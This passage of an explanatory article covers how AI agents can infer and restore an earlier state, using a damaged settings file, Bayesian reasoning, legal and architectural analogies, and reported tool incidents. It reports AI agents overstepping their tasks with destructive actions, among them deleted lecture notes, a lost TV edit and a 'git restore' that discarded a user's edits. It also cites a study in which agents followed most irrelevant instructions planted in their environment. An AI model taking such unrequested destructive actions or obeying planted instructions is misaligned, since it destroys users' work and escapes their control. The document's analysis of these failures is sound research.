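# Restoration Goals: How an AI Agent Can Infer and Recover an Original State It Never Observed

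## What a restoration task asks of an agent

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by running commands, editing files, using websites or, in a robot, moving objects. Most goals people give agents describe something new, such as a report to write or a table to fill. A restoration goal is to bring something to an earlier or intended state, which the user refers to without describing, as in "put it back", "fix it" or "get my files back". The target state is the state the restoration should produce, and the damage is the change it should undo, whoever or whatever caused it.

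Restoration requests are ordinary. A billing program prints wrong totals after an update, and its owner wants it repaired. A professor wants lost data back. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said that the AI model Claude had deleted a year of his lecture notes while renumbering pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he recovered them through the file-syncing service Dropbox. A programmer wants to undo a change made to the code last Tuesday. Git, the usual tool for keeping versions of code, has a command for this called `git revert`. *Your AI Just Force-Pushed Over a Day of Work. Now What?* (2026) explains that the command computes the opposite of an old change and records it as a new one.

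The remaining kind of request concerns side effects, which are changes an agent makes that its task did not call for. For example, an agent tidying a directory might silently overwrite files the user wanted to keep. *ReTerm* (2026), a paper on training command-line agents to recover from failure, contains a prompt for roughly this situation. The agent learns that its last attempt failed and that nobody has reset the environment. It must then repair any incorrect changes, which the prompt does not list, while preserving useful progress and finishing the job.

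### Goals that somebody describes or shows

In *Rearrangement*, Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020) proposed a standard task in which a robot brings a room into a specified state. They described several ways to specify that state. The designer can give coordinates for each object, a photograph, a sentence, or a set of logical conditions (this plate on that table). Each gives the robot some description of the end state, though it may be incomplete. A photograph, for example, doesn't show what is inside a closed cupboard.

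The last option comes closest to restoration. The robot first sees the room in its goal condition and is later told to "make it like it was before". For example, a home robot that has seen the kitchen clean can clean it up after a messy session. Without that earlier visit, the robot could receive the same instruction but would lack the information it needs to follow it.

Work on software agents tends to supply the target too. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, define recovery as a function that maps the present state to the state a given number of steps earlier, and they give their dedicated recovery agent an image of the earlier screen. The image doesn't capture the whole state, because a hidden configuration file can change while the screen looks identical, so they split every state into a visible and a hidden part and add extra context to represent the hidden part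 of the target. Their experiments test whether an agent can return to a state it has been shown. Working out what the earlier state was is a separate skill, on which there is little research. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information across sessions and found far more on storing and retrieving state than on recovering it.

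*No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents fill in a goal from their surroundings. It took 89 command-line tasks, removed necessary information from the instructions, and put it where an agent would naturally look, next to an irrelevant instruction. GPT-5.5, the most capable of the ten models tested, solved 73% of the tasks with full instructions and 62% when it had to find the missing information. It also carried out about three quarters of the irrelevant instructions it came across. Restoring a deleted setting is harder than these tasks, because the missing information is rarely written down in the environment.

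### A damaged settings file

One small case will serve throughout. Several people share a settings file for a service, and its history on one morning runs as follows.

| Time | Event | Lines in the file afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The file is in use | `port = 8080`, `timeout = 300` |
| 10:00 | An agent's edit deletes the port line | `timeout = 300` |
| 11:00 | A colleague adds a useful line | `timeout = 300`, `retries = 3` |
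| 12:00 | The user says "put it back how it was" | unchanged |

The table does not show that the timeout of 300 was already a mistake at 09:00; whoever typed it meant 30. The agent that receives the noon request has no memory of the 09:00 file, so it doesn't know the port number or that the timeout was mistyped, and it may not know at first that the 11:00 line is new.

### What survives of the original

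The difficulty of a restoration task depends heavily on what information about the original state remains. The task is easiest when there is a snapshot, a complete copy of the state deliberately saved before a change. *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing agent state, takes snapshots at chosen points between an agent's actions, covering both the local machine and remote services such as databases. Rolling back restores both to the chosen point, while the agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt.

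Wang and Qi's *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) gives an idea of how much a saved copy helps. They changed the written instructions of an airline customer-service agent, undid the change, and counted how many test tasks ended the same way as before. Such agents behave somewhat randomly, so only 95% of outcomes matched even when nothing was changed. Restoring the saved instructions matched that level. They used a different set of tasks to test undos that had to be generated afresh because there was no saved copy. On those tasks, 98% of outcomes matched when nothing was changed, and agreement was 16 percentage points lower after the generated undos. This result comes from only three undos of one kind of change, but the gap is much larger than random variation would explain.

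Waghmare and Sufi (2026) argue in *Can You Undo It?* that an agent can restore a prior state exactly only if it has a full record of that state, it has the authority to write the state back without someone else's help, and no outsider has already seen or acted on the changed state. A backup meets only the first condition.

More often, the agent has only traces, which are anything surviving in the present that carries information about the earlier state, such as a log, a copy or a fragment. A snapshot is the limiting case in which the trace is complete. In October 2026, the makers of the Swedish version of the television show *The Challenge* lost the finished edit of a season weeks before release, and the backup had also failed. Press sources blamed an AI agent with access to the server, while the broadcaster TV4 blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent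 reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The raw footage survived, so the editors can recut the season, but the footage only limits what the lost edit could have contained and doesn't show where the cuts fell.

Sometimes nothing records the original, and the agent has to infer it from purpose and custom. *TIDEE* (Sarch, Fang and colleagues, 2022) presents a simulated household robot that tidies rooms it has never seen tidy. The robot learned where things usually go from a separate set of training houses. In a new room, it looks for objects that seem out of place, predicts a plausible surface for each, finds that surface and puts the object there. Human judges preferred its results to those of stripped-down versions of the same system. But the robot aims to put a remote control where remote controls are usually kept, and its owner may have kept it somewhere unusual.

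For the settings file, these situations correspond to having a backup from 09:00, a few lines in the service's log, or only general knowledge of what such files contain. More than one situation can apply to the same file. Even a perfect copy from 09:00 does not contain 30, because 30 was never in the file.

### The basic model

What follows needs a little notation, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how agents choose sequences of actions to earn reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) is a long, standard treatment.

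A state $s$ is a complete description of the relevant world at one moment. In the example, it covers the text of the file, the logs, any backups, the running service and the contents of the colleague's laptop. Traces are therefore part of the present state. An action $a$ is something the agent can do, such as writing a line. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The result is uncertain because commands can fail and other people can save files. A reward $r(s)$ is a number that scores a state, and a policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing its next action from what it has seen so far. A good policy has a high expected total reward, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

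*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), like most other texts, defines a Markov decision process by its states, actions, transition probabilities and reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In restoration, the process is nearly always partially observable, meaning that the agent sees only observations $o$ that depend on the state, never the state itself.

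To this a restoration task adds a past. Let $s_0$ be the earlier state, $s_1$ the state just after the damage and $s_2$ the present state:

$$s_0 \;\rightarrow\; s_1 \;\rightarrow\; s_2 \;\rightarrow\; o$$

The first arrow, $P(s_1 \mid s_0)$, is the damage process. It describes how likely each kind of damage is, given the original. The second, $P(s_2 \mid s_1)$, covers later events, including any later work (legitimate changes made after the damage that a restoration should keep). The last, $P(o \mid s_2)$, describes what the agent sees of the present. In the example, $s_0$ is the state at 09:00, $s_1$ is the state just after the 10:00 edit, and $s_2$ is the state at noon.

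The agent wants to reason against the arrows, from $o$ back to $s_0$. It starts with a prior probability $P(s_0)$, its degree of belief in each possible original before it looks at the evidence. After looking, it holds a posterior probability $P(s_0 \mid o)$, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(s_0 \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid s_0)\,P(s_0)}{P(o)}$$

The term $P(o \mid s_0)$ says how probable the evidence would be if $s_0$ were the true original. To compute it, one adds up every route from that original to the evidence:

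$$P(o \mid s_0) = \sum_{s_1, s_2} P(s_1 \mid s_0)\,P(s_2 \mid s_1)\,P(o \mid s_2)$$

The denominator $P(o)$ only makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the file's original port was either 8080 or 3000, and convention alone makes the agent 70% confident in 8080. The agent then finds a script that connects to port 8080. Suppose it would find such a script with probability 0.8 if the file had read 8080, and 0.1 if it had read 3000. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for 8080 and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for 3000, so the posterior for 8080 is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.03), or about 95%.

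Agents in partially observable settings routinely update beliefs about states they can't observe directly. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) describes the usual method, in which an agent starts with a distribution over states and revises it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. This method tracks the present state, but restoration needs a belief about a past one. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) is closer to restoration. In its model, a robot enters a room after a person has been acting there and infers what the person must have been doing. The robot is trying to learn the person's preferences rather than the room's earlier condition, but the inference has the same structure. The model assumes that the robot knows how its world works, because otherwise it could hardly tell whether a person had produced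 some feature of the room. Likewise, a restoration agent with a poor model of the damage could hardly tell whether `timeout = 300` is part of the damage, an old mistake or a deliberate choice.

### Where the task comes apart

The target state has its own symbol, $s^*$, because nothing in the model makes it equal to $s_0$. Even an agent that knows the whole history still has to determine what the target is, because "how it was" can mean the file just before the damage, the file as it would now be without the damage, the file its owner meant to have, or any file that works equally well. Whether the agent can know the target and whether it can reach it are separate questions. An agent can easily enter any port number in the settings file, including the right one, without knowing which is right. Conversely, everyone may know exactly what a page looked like before a public message went up, but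 deleting the message will not make its readers forget it. The agent must also keep other things intact, which for the settings file includes a line that did not exist at 09:00.

An agent that gets one of these wrong may leave things worse than if it had done nothing, even if it does everything else well. Shah and colleagues describe reinforcement-learning agents as indifferent to whatever the reward leaves out. An agent told to make the file match its 09:00 text will delete the colleague's line, because the goal gives that line no value. Waghmare and Sufi tried whole-file rollback on small text files that someone else had edited in the meantime, and it erased the later edit in all eight trials.

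*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) supports this with a theoretical model of a person who cares about several features of the world and an agent whose reward covers only some of them. When resources are limited and certain other conditions hold, optimising the incomplete reward indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent that acts with no information at all with a highly capable one that pursues an objective unrelated to what its designer wants. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent one maximising an arbitrary score rearranges its surroundings to raise that score. These results concern fixed objectives and extreme capability, so they give no reason to expect a catastrophe from an agent restoring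 a settings file. Even at that small scale, though, a wrong objective seems to do more harm when the agent pursuing it is more capable.

A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, posted an example on the company's forum under the title *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*. The user had asked the agent to leave certain files out of a commit, the step that saves changes into Git's history. The agent ran `git restore` on one of them, which returned the file to its last committed version and discarded the edits made since, including several new bibliography entries. Those entries would have stayed in the file if the agent had done nothing. Neither Git's history nor Cursor's own held a copy to recover them from.

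## Which earlier state is meant

In that last case, `git restore` worked correctly, but the user had never wanted the last committed version back. A request to restore something can fail the same way if the agent picks the wrong meaning of the four for "how it was".

The target could be the state just before the damage (the historical reading) or the state that would exist now if the damage had not happened (the counterfactual reading). It could also be what the owner or designer meant the thing to be, even if it was never that way (the intended reading), or any state that serves the owner's purposes as well as the original did (the functional reading). Each reading gives a different answer for the settings file.

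| Reading | Target for the settings file |
|---|---|
| Historical | `port = 8080`, `timeout = 300` |
| Counterfactual | `port = 8080`, `timeout = 300`, `retries = 3` |
| Intended | `port = 8080`, `timeout = 30`, `retries = 3` |
| Functional | Any file with which the service runs properly |

In the notation of the basic model, let $f(s)$ be only the part of the world the user wants back, here the text of the settings file. The historical reading sets $f(s^*) = f(s_0)$. The counterfactual reading removes the first transition from the history, so that $s_1 = s_0$, and keeps the rest of the morning's events, which lead to a hypothetical noon state $s_2'$. The target is then $f(s^*) = f(s_2')$. For the functional reading, let $U(s)$ measure how well a state serves the owner's purposes. Any state with $U(s^*) \ge U(s_0)$ qualifies, so the target is a set of states. The intended reading has no such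 formula, because the intended value, 30, existed only in someone's mind.

The counterfactual target is the file as it would be now if the damage had never happened, and it depends on why later edits were made. If the colleague had planned the `retries` line for a week, it would have been added anyway and belongs in the target. If the colleague added it because the service had been failing since ten o'clock without a port, then without the damage there would have been no failures and no new line, so the target is the 09:00 text. The colleague may still want to keep the line, so preserving later work is a separate aim from reconstructing the undamaged file, although the two usually lead to the same result.

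Under the functional reading, if the service defaults to port 8080 when the file names no port, the noon file already works as well as the original and the agent has nothing to do. A user who asked for the port line back might not be satisfied with that. But this is the only reading an agent can check without knowing anything about the past, by starting the service and seeing whether it runs.

The choice between the historical, counterfactual and intended targets often doesn't matter, because all three are the same text if nobody has touched the file since the damage and it had no mistakes before. They differ when time has passed or the original was flawed.

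### The Chorzów factory

Lawyers have had to choose between the historical and counterfactual readings because large sums depend on the choice. In July 1922 Poland took over a nitrate factory at Chorzów, in Upper Silesia, from two German companies. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that the seizure broke a treaty protecting German property in the region. By the time the Court ruled on compensation, in September 1928, the German and Polish governments agreed that the factory could not be returned, so the Court had to decide what sum would replace it.

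In the judgment, which WorldCourts reproduces, the Court would have accepted a historical measure, the factory's value on the day of the taking plus interest, if Poland had been entitled to expropriate and had merely failed to pay. Since Poland had no such right, the 1922 value might leave the owners worse off than if Poland had kept to the treaty. Reparation therefore had to "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act" and re-establish the situation that would probably have existed without it.

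Nobody could observe what the factory would have been like in 1928 if the companies had kept it, so the Court asked experts for its 1922 value and the profit or loss it would probably have made since then. It also asked what the factory would be worth in 1928 if it had stayed with its owners, either largely unchanged or developed in step with similar plants. For comparison, it named a factory at Piesteritz under the same management, which made the question considerably less hypothetical. The experts had to subtract any new capital that the development would have required. The Court refused to count the harm that Chorzów might have done by competing with the owners' other factories, partly because it was too speculative.

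An agent can use the Piesteritz method. If a second server runs the same service and its settings file was not damaged, that server's current file is good evidence of what the first server's file would now contain without the damage.

Law sometimes uses the historical reading instead of the counterfactual one. When the International Law Commission (1993), the United Nations body that drafts rules of international law, defined "restitution in kind", which means giving back the thing itself, it cited legal scholars on both sides. It chose the historical definition, partly because an earlier state is a matter of fact and needs no "theoretical reconstruction". The wrongdoer would first return the thing as it was, then pay compensation for whatever the injured country had lost in the meantime, so the remedy as a whole draws on both readings.

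This arrangement suits ships better than files. Returning a ship doesn't normally destroy anything, and the money can be paid later. But restoring the file by writing the 09:00 text over the noon version causes a new loss, because it deletes the colleague's line. An agent that wants the certainty of the historical reading can still apply it to the port line alone, where the past record is what matters.

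### Completing a building that never was complete

Both legal definitions presuppose that the original state was satisfactory. Builders often left medieval churches unfinished, and later generations altered them, so an architect restoring one may find no single past state worth returning to.

Eugène Viollet-le-Duc, who restored the spire of Notre-Dame in Paris, drew a radical conclusion from this. In his 1860s essay *Restauration*, which a Mexican journal reprinted in 2017, he wrote that restoring a building means re-establishing it in "a complete state that may never have existed". (The 1875 English translation, *On Restoration*, has "could never have existed", which is stronger than the French.) This is the strongest form of the intended reading. *Viollet-le-Duc, an inspired vision of restoration* (Gaussuin, 2024) describes how Viollet-le-Duc reinvented statues on Notre-Dame's portals and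 in its Kings' Gallery that had been destroyed in the Revolution.

Viollet-le-Duc is more careful in his examples than in his slogan. If a twelfth-century building had no gutters, thirteenth-century builders added some, and the whole top of the wall now needs rebuilding, he keeps the gutters in thirteenth-century style because they corrected a defect. If an accident brought down the original vaults, later builders replaced them in the style of their own day, and the replacements are now failing, he returns to the original form. But if the replacements are beautiful, and stained-glass windows and outside buttresses depend on them, he keeps the later form. He concludes that absolute principles can lead to absurdity.

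He also allows for the functional reading. A restored building should be no less convenient than before, and an architect who refuses to install heating because the Middle Ages had none makes the congregation catch cold for the sake of archaeology. For new needs like this, he advises imagining what the first architect would do if he came back and were given today's requirements. He admits that this is a slippery slope. Guesswork worries him even more, because an architect who gets one feature wrong will infer further errors from it, and the more logically the architect reasons, the further he gets from the truth.

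The English critic John Ruskin rejected restoration altogether. Arhitectura (2018), a Romanian architecture magazine, presents his view alongside Viollet-le-Duc's. Ruskin held that restoration was the most complete destruction a building could suffer, that it misrepresented what it had destroyed, and that it was as impossible as raising the dead. His claim that it is impossible makes sense if a building's value lies in the actual stones its makers cut, because new stones can't then replace them.

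That part of Ruskin's objection hardly applies to a settings file, because a retyped `port = 8080` is as good as the one that the 10:00 edit deleted. His charge of falsification does apply. If an agent changes the timeout to 30 and reports that it "restored" the file, its user will believe that the timeout was 30 at nine o'clock. Someone trying to explain that morning's slow responses would then rely on a false history. The user may welcome the new value, but the agent has to report it as a correction.

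### How much sameness is enough

Choosing a reading does not settle how closely the result must match the target. *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) approaches this question with the example of a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket at the front of the pool holds water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. The robot's quickest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way. The question is whether the kick is reversible.

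Whether kicking a bucket of water into a pool is reversible depends on what people care about, even though the physical event is the same each time. If they care only about the rough quantity of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If they care about the salt balance, perhaps because somebody prepared the water for an industrial process, reversing the kick takes a lot of difficult work. If they care about the exact molecules, as in Armstrong's example of water from the last bath that someone's beloved husband took before he died, the kick is irreversible.

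We can call two states equivalent, $s \sim s'$, when the relevant people don't care about the difference between them. A restoration succeeds if it reaches any state equivalent to $s^*$. A great many states are equivalent to the original bucket if people care only about quantity, but almost none are if they care about the exact molecules. Under this definition, the historical reading reduces to the functional one when the owner cares only about what the thing does.

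Armstrong was writing about low-impact AI, the project of building agents that avoid large unwanted changes to the world. He concluded that no measure of impact or irreversibility can work without some information about human preferences. The robot cannot avoid the problem by always walking around the bucket, because nearly every action does irreversible harm according to some conceivable set of preferences, and an agent that avoided all such harm would never act.

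Alex Turner replied in the comments that this was "the wrong framing". Turner had developed attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. The method is meant to stop an agent from taking power away from people, so that they can still get the agent to do what they want. He wrote that it does not try to work out what people would count as an impact on them, and that literal reversibility matters little to it. In the pool example, the robot would walk round the bucket, because kicking it would change how well the robot could achieve most of those other goals.

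Victoria Krakovna, who also works on side effects, thought the talk of molecules had distracted from Armstrong's main point. She restated it this way: a measure with no information about human values could give the same penalty for kicking a precious bucket as for kicking a worthless one. Armstrong called this an excellent summary. Turner found it cogent but said a deeper disagreement remained about what such methods need to achieve.

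Other commenters proposed approaches that don't rely on human values. Michael Cohen suggested that losing an expensive salt mixture would automatically draw a higher penalty, because it sets back every goal the mixture is useful for by roughly the cost of making it again. Donald Hobson proposed looking at physical consequences, so a slight difference in the water would matter if it made a reactor explode. Both ideas handle the industrial bucket fairly well, but neither seems able to handle the bath water, which has no practical use and no large physical effects. Armstrong made much the same objection to Hobson.

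Krakovna answered that impact measures need not be free of human values, provided that they need less information than learning those values in full. She suggested that a designer could lower the weight on the penalty when the task is urgent, such as putting out a fire at the far end of the pool. The designer could also give more weight to some states or goals than to others, perhaps by inferring what people care about from the state in which the agent finds the world. Armstrong agreed entirely, saying that such methods need some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can still agree on what counts as low impact.

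Turner's reply is a good one when the agent has some other job, because the agent can often leave the bucket alone without knowing what the water means to anyone. It doesn't help an agent told to refill the bucket. That agent has to decide when the water is close enough to the original, which depends on what somebody cares about. Armstrong's conclusion therefore holds more firmly for restoration than for the problem he was discussing. His "not all" also holds, because an agent restoring the settings file needs to know whether anyone minds a changed line order or a lost comment, and whether a security check compares the file byte by byte, but little else about what its user values.

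### Undo in Cursor

Developers have to decide in advance which earlier state Undo restores, and users may expect a different one. In early February 2026, a user of Cursor, the code editor in the bibliography case, reported such a mismatch in *Undo suggestion deletes entire file after accepting a created file*. After the user accepted a file the agent had created, the agent suggested a tiny change, such as one extra space in a comment. Clicking Undo on that suggestion deleted the whole file. Someone who replied confirmed the behaviour and logged it as a bug. In *Undo deletes file created by Agent after multiple edits*, another user lost a file while trying to undo only the latest of several edits.

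Later threads explained that if the agent created a file during the current session, Cursor's undo took the file's "original state" to be no file at all, and so deleted it. A reply in *Reverting Changes is Complelty Broken* (2026) described this as "by design", though not very intuitive. Another, in *Changes getting applied without asking, existing files getting deleted when undoing changes*, called the deletions one of the most common complaints and said that the next update should change how undo handled new files. These replies leave it unclear whether Cursor considered the behaviour a design choice or a fault.

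The software's behavior and its users' expectations both fit the historical reading, but they differed on which changes counted as the damage. For the users, the damage was only the last suggestion. The file existed just before that suggestion, and in the first case its owner had already accepted it. The software counted everything the agent had done to the file, and before all of that the file did not exist. "The state just before the damage" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which change, or which run of changes, counts as the damage.

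Letting the user pick the moment removes much of this ambiguity. Cursor also has checkpoints, and according to a forum reply in *Cursor 3*, a user can choose an earlier message and return all file changes to their state at that prompt. However, Cursor's documentation says that checkpoints track only the agent's changes, not the user's manual edits, so a checkpoint may be an incomplete record of the project.

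A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reported something similar in *Bug Report*. The restore button on an earlier message offered to delete files that the agent had created or modified after that message. Deleting the created files fits the historical reading, since they did not exist at the chosen moment, but deleting files that already existed and were only modified fits none of the four readings.

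### Cues that pick out a reading

An agent can often tell which reading its user has in mind, and the wording of the request is the easiest evidence to check. "Give me this morning's version" points to the historical reading. "Undo your last edit" points to the counterfactual one, since it names one change to remove and implies that the rest should stay. "Get it working again" points to the functional reading, while "fix it" could be functional or intended, depending on whether the thing ever worked. Wording is weaker evidence when the user doesn't know the whole history. The user who says "put it back how it was" at noon may not know about the colleague's line, in which case they can't have meant to remove it.

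It also matters who caused the damage. In the Chorzów judgment, the measure of compensation for the factory depended on whether Poland had the right to take it. A user who deleted a line on purpose and then changed their mind probably just wants the old line back. If an agent deleted it by mistake, the user can reasonably expect to be no worse off than if the agent had done nothing, which is the counterfactual reading with inaction as the point of comparison. That can include harm beyond the file, such as jobs that failed while the port was missing.

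If other people have built on the present state, following the historical reading does more harm. Viollet-le-Duc's later vaults were worth keeping because windows and buttresses had come to depend on them. The colleague's line is a smaller example. An explicit instruction can still override this cue. A user who knows about the 11:00 edit and still asks for the 09:00 file should get it, though the agent should preferably keep a copy of the newer version.

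Whether an agent should restore a thing's flaws depends on what the thing is for. A settings file exists to make a service run, so correcting a mistyped timeout from 300 to 30 could improve it. If the same file were evidence in an inquiry into why the service was slow, that correction would ruin it, because its value would lie in showing what the file really contained. For an archive or a log, the historical reading is the right one, and the agent should restore the mistakes too.

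For the noon request, most of these cues point to the counterfactual target. An agent caused the damage, a colleague has since added something useful, and the user's words are compatible with keeping it. The agent should put back `port = 8080` and leave `retries = 3` alone. The timeout is harder to judge, because 300 seconds is a plausible setting and the user hasn't complained about it. The agent should leave it at 300 and mention that it looks high, since changing it on a guess might make things worse than they were at nine o'clock, and leaving it won't.

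## Inferring a lost state from the traces it left

For the noon request, the agent has decided to put the port line back and leave the other lines alone. It still needs the number. The number is a hidden variable, with one true value that the agent can only estimate, using Bayes' rule from the basic model. The rule is easier to read without its denominator:

$$P(s_0 \mid o) \;\propto\; P(o \mid s_0)\,P(s_0)$$

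The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The likelihood $P(o \mid s_0)$ comes from the agent's damage model, which here covers everything between the original state and what the agent now sees, including which traces survived.

### Three candidate ports

The earlier calculation had two candidates, 8080 and 3000, and an almost decisive clue, but harder cases are more typical. Suppose the service keeps its data in PostgreSQL, a database program, and the database's settings file has lost its port line too. PostgreSQL normally uses port 5432. Administrators often give 5433 to a second database server on the same machine, and 6432 is the usual port of PgBouncer, a program that manages connections to the database. From general knowledge of such files, the agent gives 5432, 5433 and 6432 prior probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10.

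The agent then finds a fragment of an old log that mentions another database server on the same machine. If the lost port was 5433, the agent would be certain to find such a mention, because people choose 5433 to avoid a clash with another server. Suppose the probability is 0.4 if the port was 5432, and 0.5 if it was 6432.

| Port | Prior | Likelihood of the log fragment | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
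|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5432 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| 5433 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 6432 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The products add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the posterior. To see why multiplying is right, imagine 1,000 databases that have lost their port line. Of these, 750 used port 5432, and 300 of them left a log fragment like this one. All 150 that used 5433 left such a fragment, and so did 50 of the 100 that used 6432. The agent's database is one of the 500 that left a fragment like this, and 300 of those used 5432.

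The fragment fits 5433 much better than 5432, but 5432 is still the best guess because it was five times as likely before the agent saw the fragment. An agent that considered only how well each port explains the log would choose 5433 and be right 30% of the time. The fragment also made the agent less certain, lowering its confidence in 5432 from 75% to 60%. Evidence reduces uncertainty on average, but a particular piece of evidence can increase it.

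### When two originals leave the same remains

The log fragment moved the probabilities only because its likelihood differed between ports. For any two originals $a$ and $b$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(a \mid o)}{P(b \mid o)} = \frac{P(o \mid a)}{P(o \mid b)} \times \frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

If both originals would leave the same remains with the same probability, the middle fraction is 1 and the odds stay at their prior value. A log line that reads "database ready", with no port number, is an example. No amount of computing power can tell the candidates apart using such remains alone, so any reason to favor one must come from the prior or from other evidence.

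Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, put a number on this limit. They studied image restoration, where a program receives a blurred, shrunken or partly blank picture $Y$ and tries to recover the original $X$. They define the inherent uncertainty of the problem as

$$U_{\text{inherent}} = \frac{1}{2\pi e}\, e^{\frac{2}{d} h(X \mid Y)}$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the picture and $h(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy of the original given the damaged version, a measure of how widely the possible originals spread. The formula converts entropy into the same units as a variance. This uncertainty is a floor for every restoration method, and it falls to zero only if the damage is reversible.

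*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a more extreme version of the limit. Earlier researchers had reconstructed some of a neural network's training examples from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They searched for examples that satisfied certain equations linking the weights to the training examples once training has converged. Refael and colleagues proved that false examples can satisfy these equations equally well. For instance, one true example can be split into two points on opposite sides of it, and two similar examples can be merged into a point between them. If the true examples leave some direction of the data space unused, as pictures with permanently black corners do, infinitely many false sets satisfy the equations, and they can lie arbitrarily far from the true set.

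Their experiments show that accurate reconstruction depends on the prior. They trained a network on 500 artificial points, all at distance 1 from the centre of a 784-dimensional space, and then started the search for those points at various distances from the centre. Every run satisfied the equations about equally well, but runs that started at the wrong distance ended further from the real points. In a test with photographs, they shifted all the pixel values before training, which made an attacker's knowledge of normal pixel values less useful. After a small shift, the reconstructions kept vague features of a few originals, and after a large one, reconstruction failed entirely. The proofs cover one family of attacks on simple networks, so they don't rule out better reconstruction by other means.

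Outside evidence can help identify the correct original, and it matters most where many different originals fit. *Fixing the Last Mile* (2026) describes a system that repairs parts of a picture using a reference image. Removing the reference image raised the error by 68% in regions containing text or somebody's identity, but by only 1.6% in regions where the problem was overall appearance. A user can also supply the missing fact in words. *An Efficient Training Paradigm for Image Restoration via Improved Fréchet Loss* (2026) shows badly degraded text, such as a train number, that the program restores incorrectly until the user gives the correct text in the prompt.

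### Several traces of one original

An agent that can't learn enough from one trace can look for more. If two traces are independent given the original, meaning that once the original is fixed, finding one makes the other neither more nor less likely, their likelihoods multiply:

$$P(o_1, o_2 \mid s_0) = P(o_1 \mid s_0)\,P(o_2 \mid s_0)$$

Suppose the agent finds a second trace with the same likelihoods as the log fragment, 0.4 for port 5432, 1.0 for 5433 and 0.5 for 6432. The probabilities become about 41%, 51% and 8%, so the best guess changes from 5432 to 5433. But if the second trace is only a backup copy of the same log, the probabilities should stay at 60%, 30% and 10%, and an agent that counts the copy as new evidence will switch to 5433 without good reason.

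Developers often fine-tune a finished AI model, which means training it further for a particular purpose, and then publish only the altered version. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed how to recover the original weights by combining the traces left in several altered versions. One version isn't enough to determine the original, because countless combinations of an original and a change add up to the same weights. But if several versions come from the same original, it must be the same in every combination, which narrows the possibilities.

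The researchers also relied on the fact that low-rank adaptation, the fine-tuning method they studied, makes only changes with a simple mathematical structure. They therefore looked for a single set of weights from which every version differed by a simple change. With five versions of an image classifier, the typical squared error of the recovered weights was about $10^{-16}$, and the recovered model behaved almost exactly like the original. Averaging the five versions, which would work if their changes cancelled out, left an error of nearly $10^{-5}$. Both methods started from the same traces, so the difference in error comes from the methods' different assumptions about the changes.

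Recovering a language model took more versions, between eight and twelve, and recovery was less accurate when the changes were more complex. The researchers could detect a version descended from a different original, because no simple change connected it to the others. They left open the case of ordinary fine-tuning, which can alter the weights in any way. Knowing that the versions share an original helps much less there, because almost any candidate original could have been changed into each of them.

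Some facts about a model's past survive even when finer details do not. *WARP* (2026) uses a model's weights to estimate the mix of data sources it was trained on, without trying to recover individual examples. On two older language models, BERT and GPT-2-Small, its mean absolute errors were 0.046 and 0.104, each about a third lower than the best alternative's. An agent should therefore ask how much of the original its user needs. It may be unable to recover the exact wording of a lost comment in a settings file but easily able to tell that the comment warned against changing the port.

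### One answer from many possibilities

The posterior may include many possible ports, but the agent can write only one in the file. There are three common ways to choose a single answer: take the most probable original, take the average, or draw an original at random according to the posterior probabilities. The database port example shows how much these answers can differ. The last column gives the expected squared error, which is the average squared difference between the agent's answer and the truth.

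| Output | What the agent writes | Chance of being exactly right | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 5432 | 60% | 100,000 |
| Average | 5532 | 0% | 89,940 |
| Sample | 5432, 5433 or 6432 | 46% | 179,880 |

The average has the lowest squared error, but it's a port that none of the candidates would give, and the service could not connect with it. Squared error treats 5433 as nearly right when the truth is 5432, which makes sense for a timeout in seconds but not for a port, where being off by one still prevents a connection. If all wrong ports are equally bad, the most probable port is the best choice. Usually some errors do more harm than others, and a later section covers how to choose an action in that case.

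The sample looks like a poor choice on both measures, and its squared error is exactly twice that of the average. This is no accident. Let $x$ be the lost value, $\mu$ its posterior average and $V$ its posterior variance, which is the expected squared distance of $x$ from $\mu$. Answering $\mu$ gives an expected squared error of $V$, the lowest possible. A sample $\hat{x}$ comes from the same distribution, so its expected squared distance from $\mu$ is also $V$. The sample and the truth are independent given the remains, so their deviations from $\mu$ neither cancel nor reinforce each other on average, and the two variances add:

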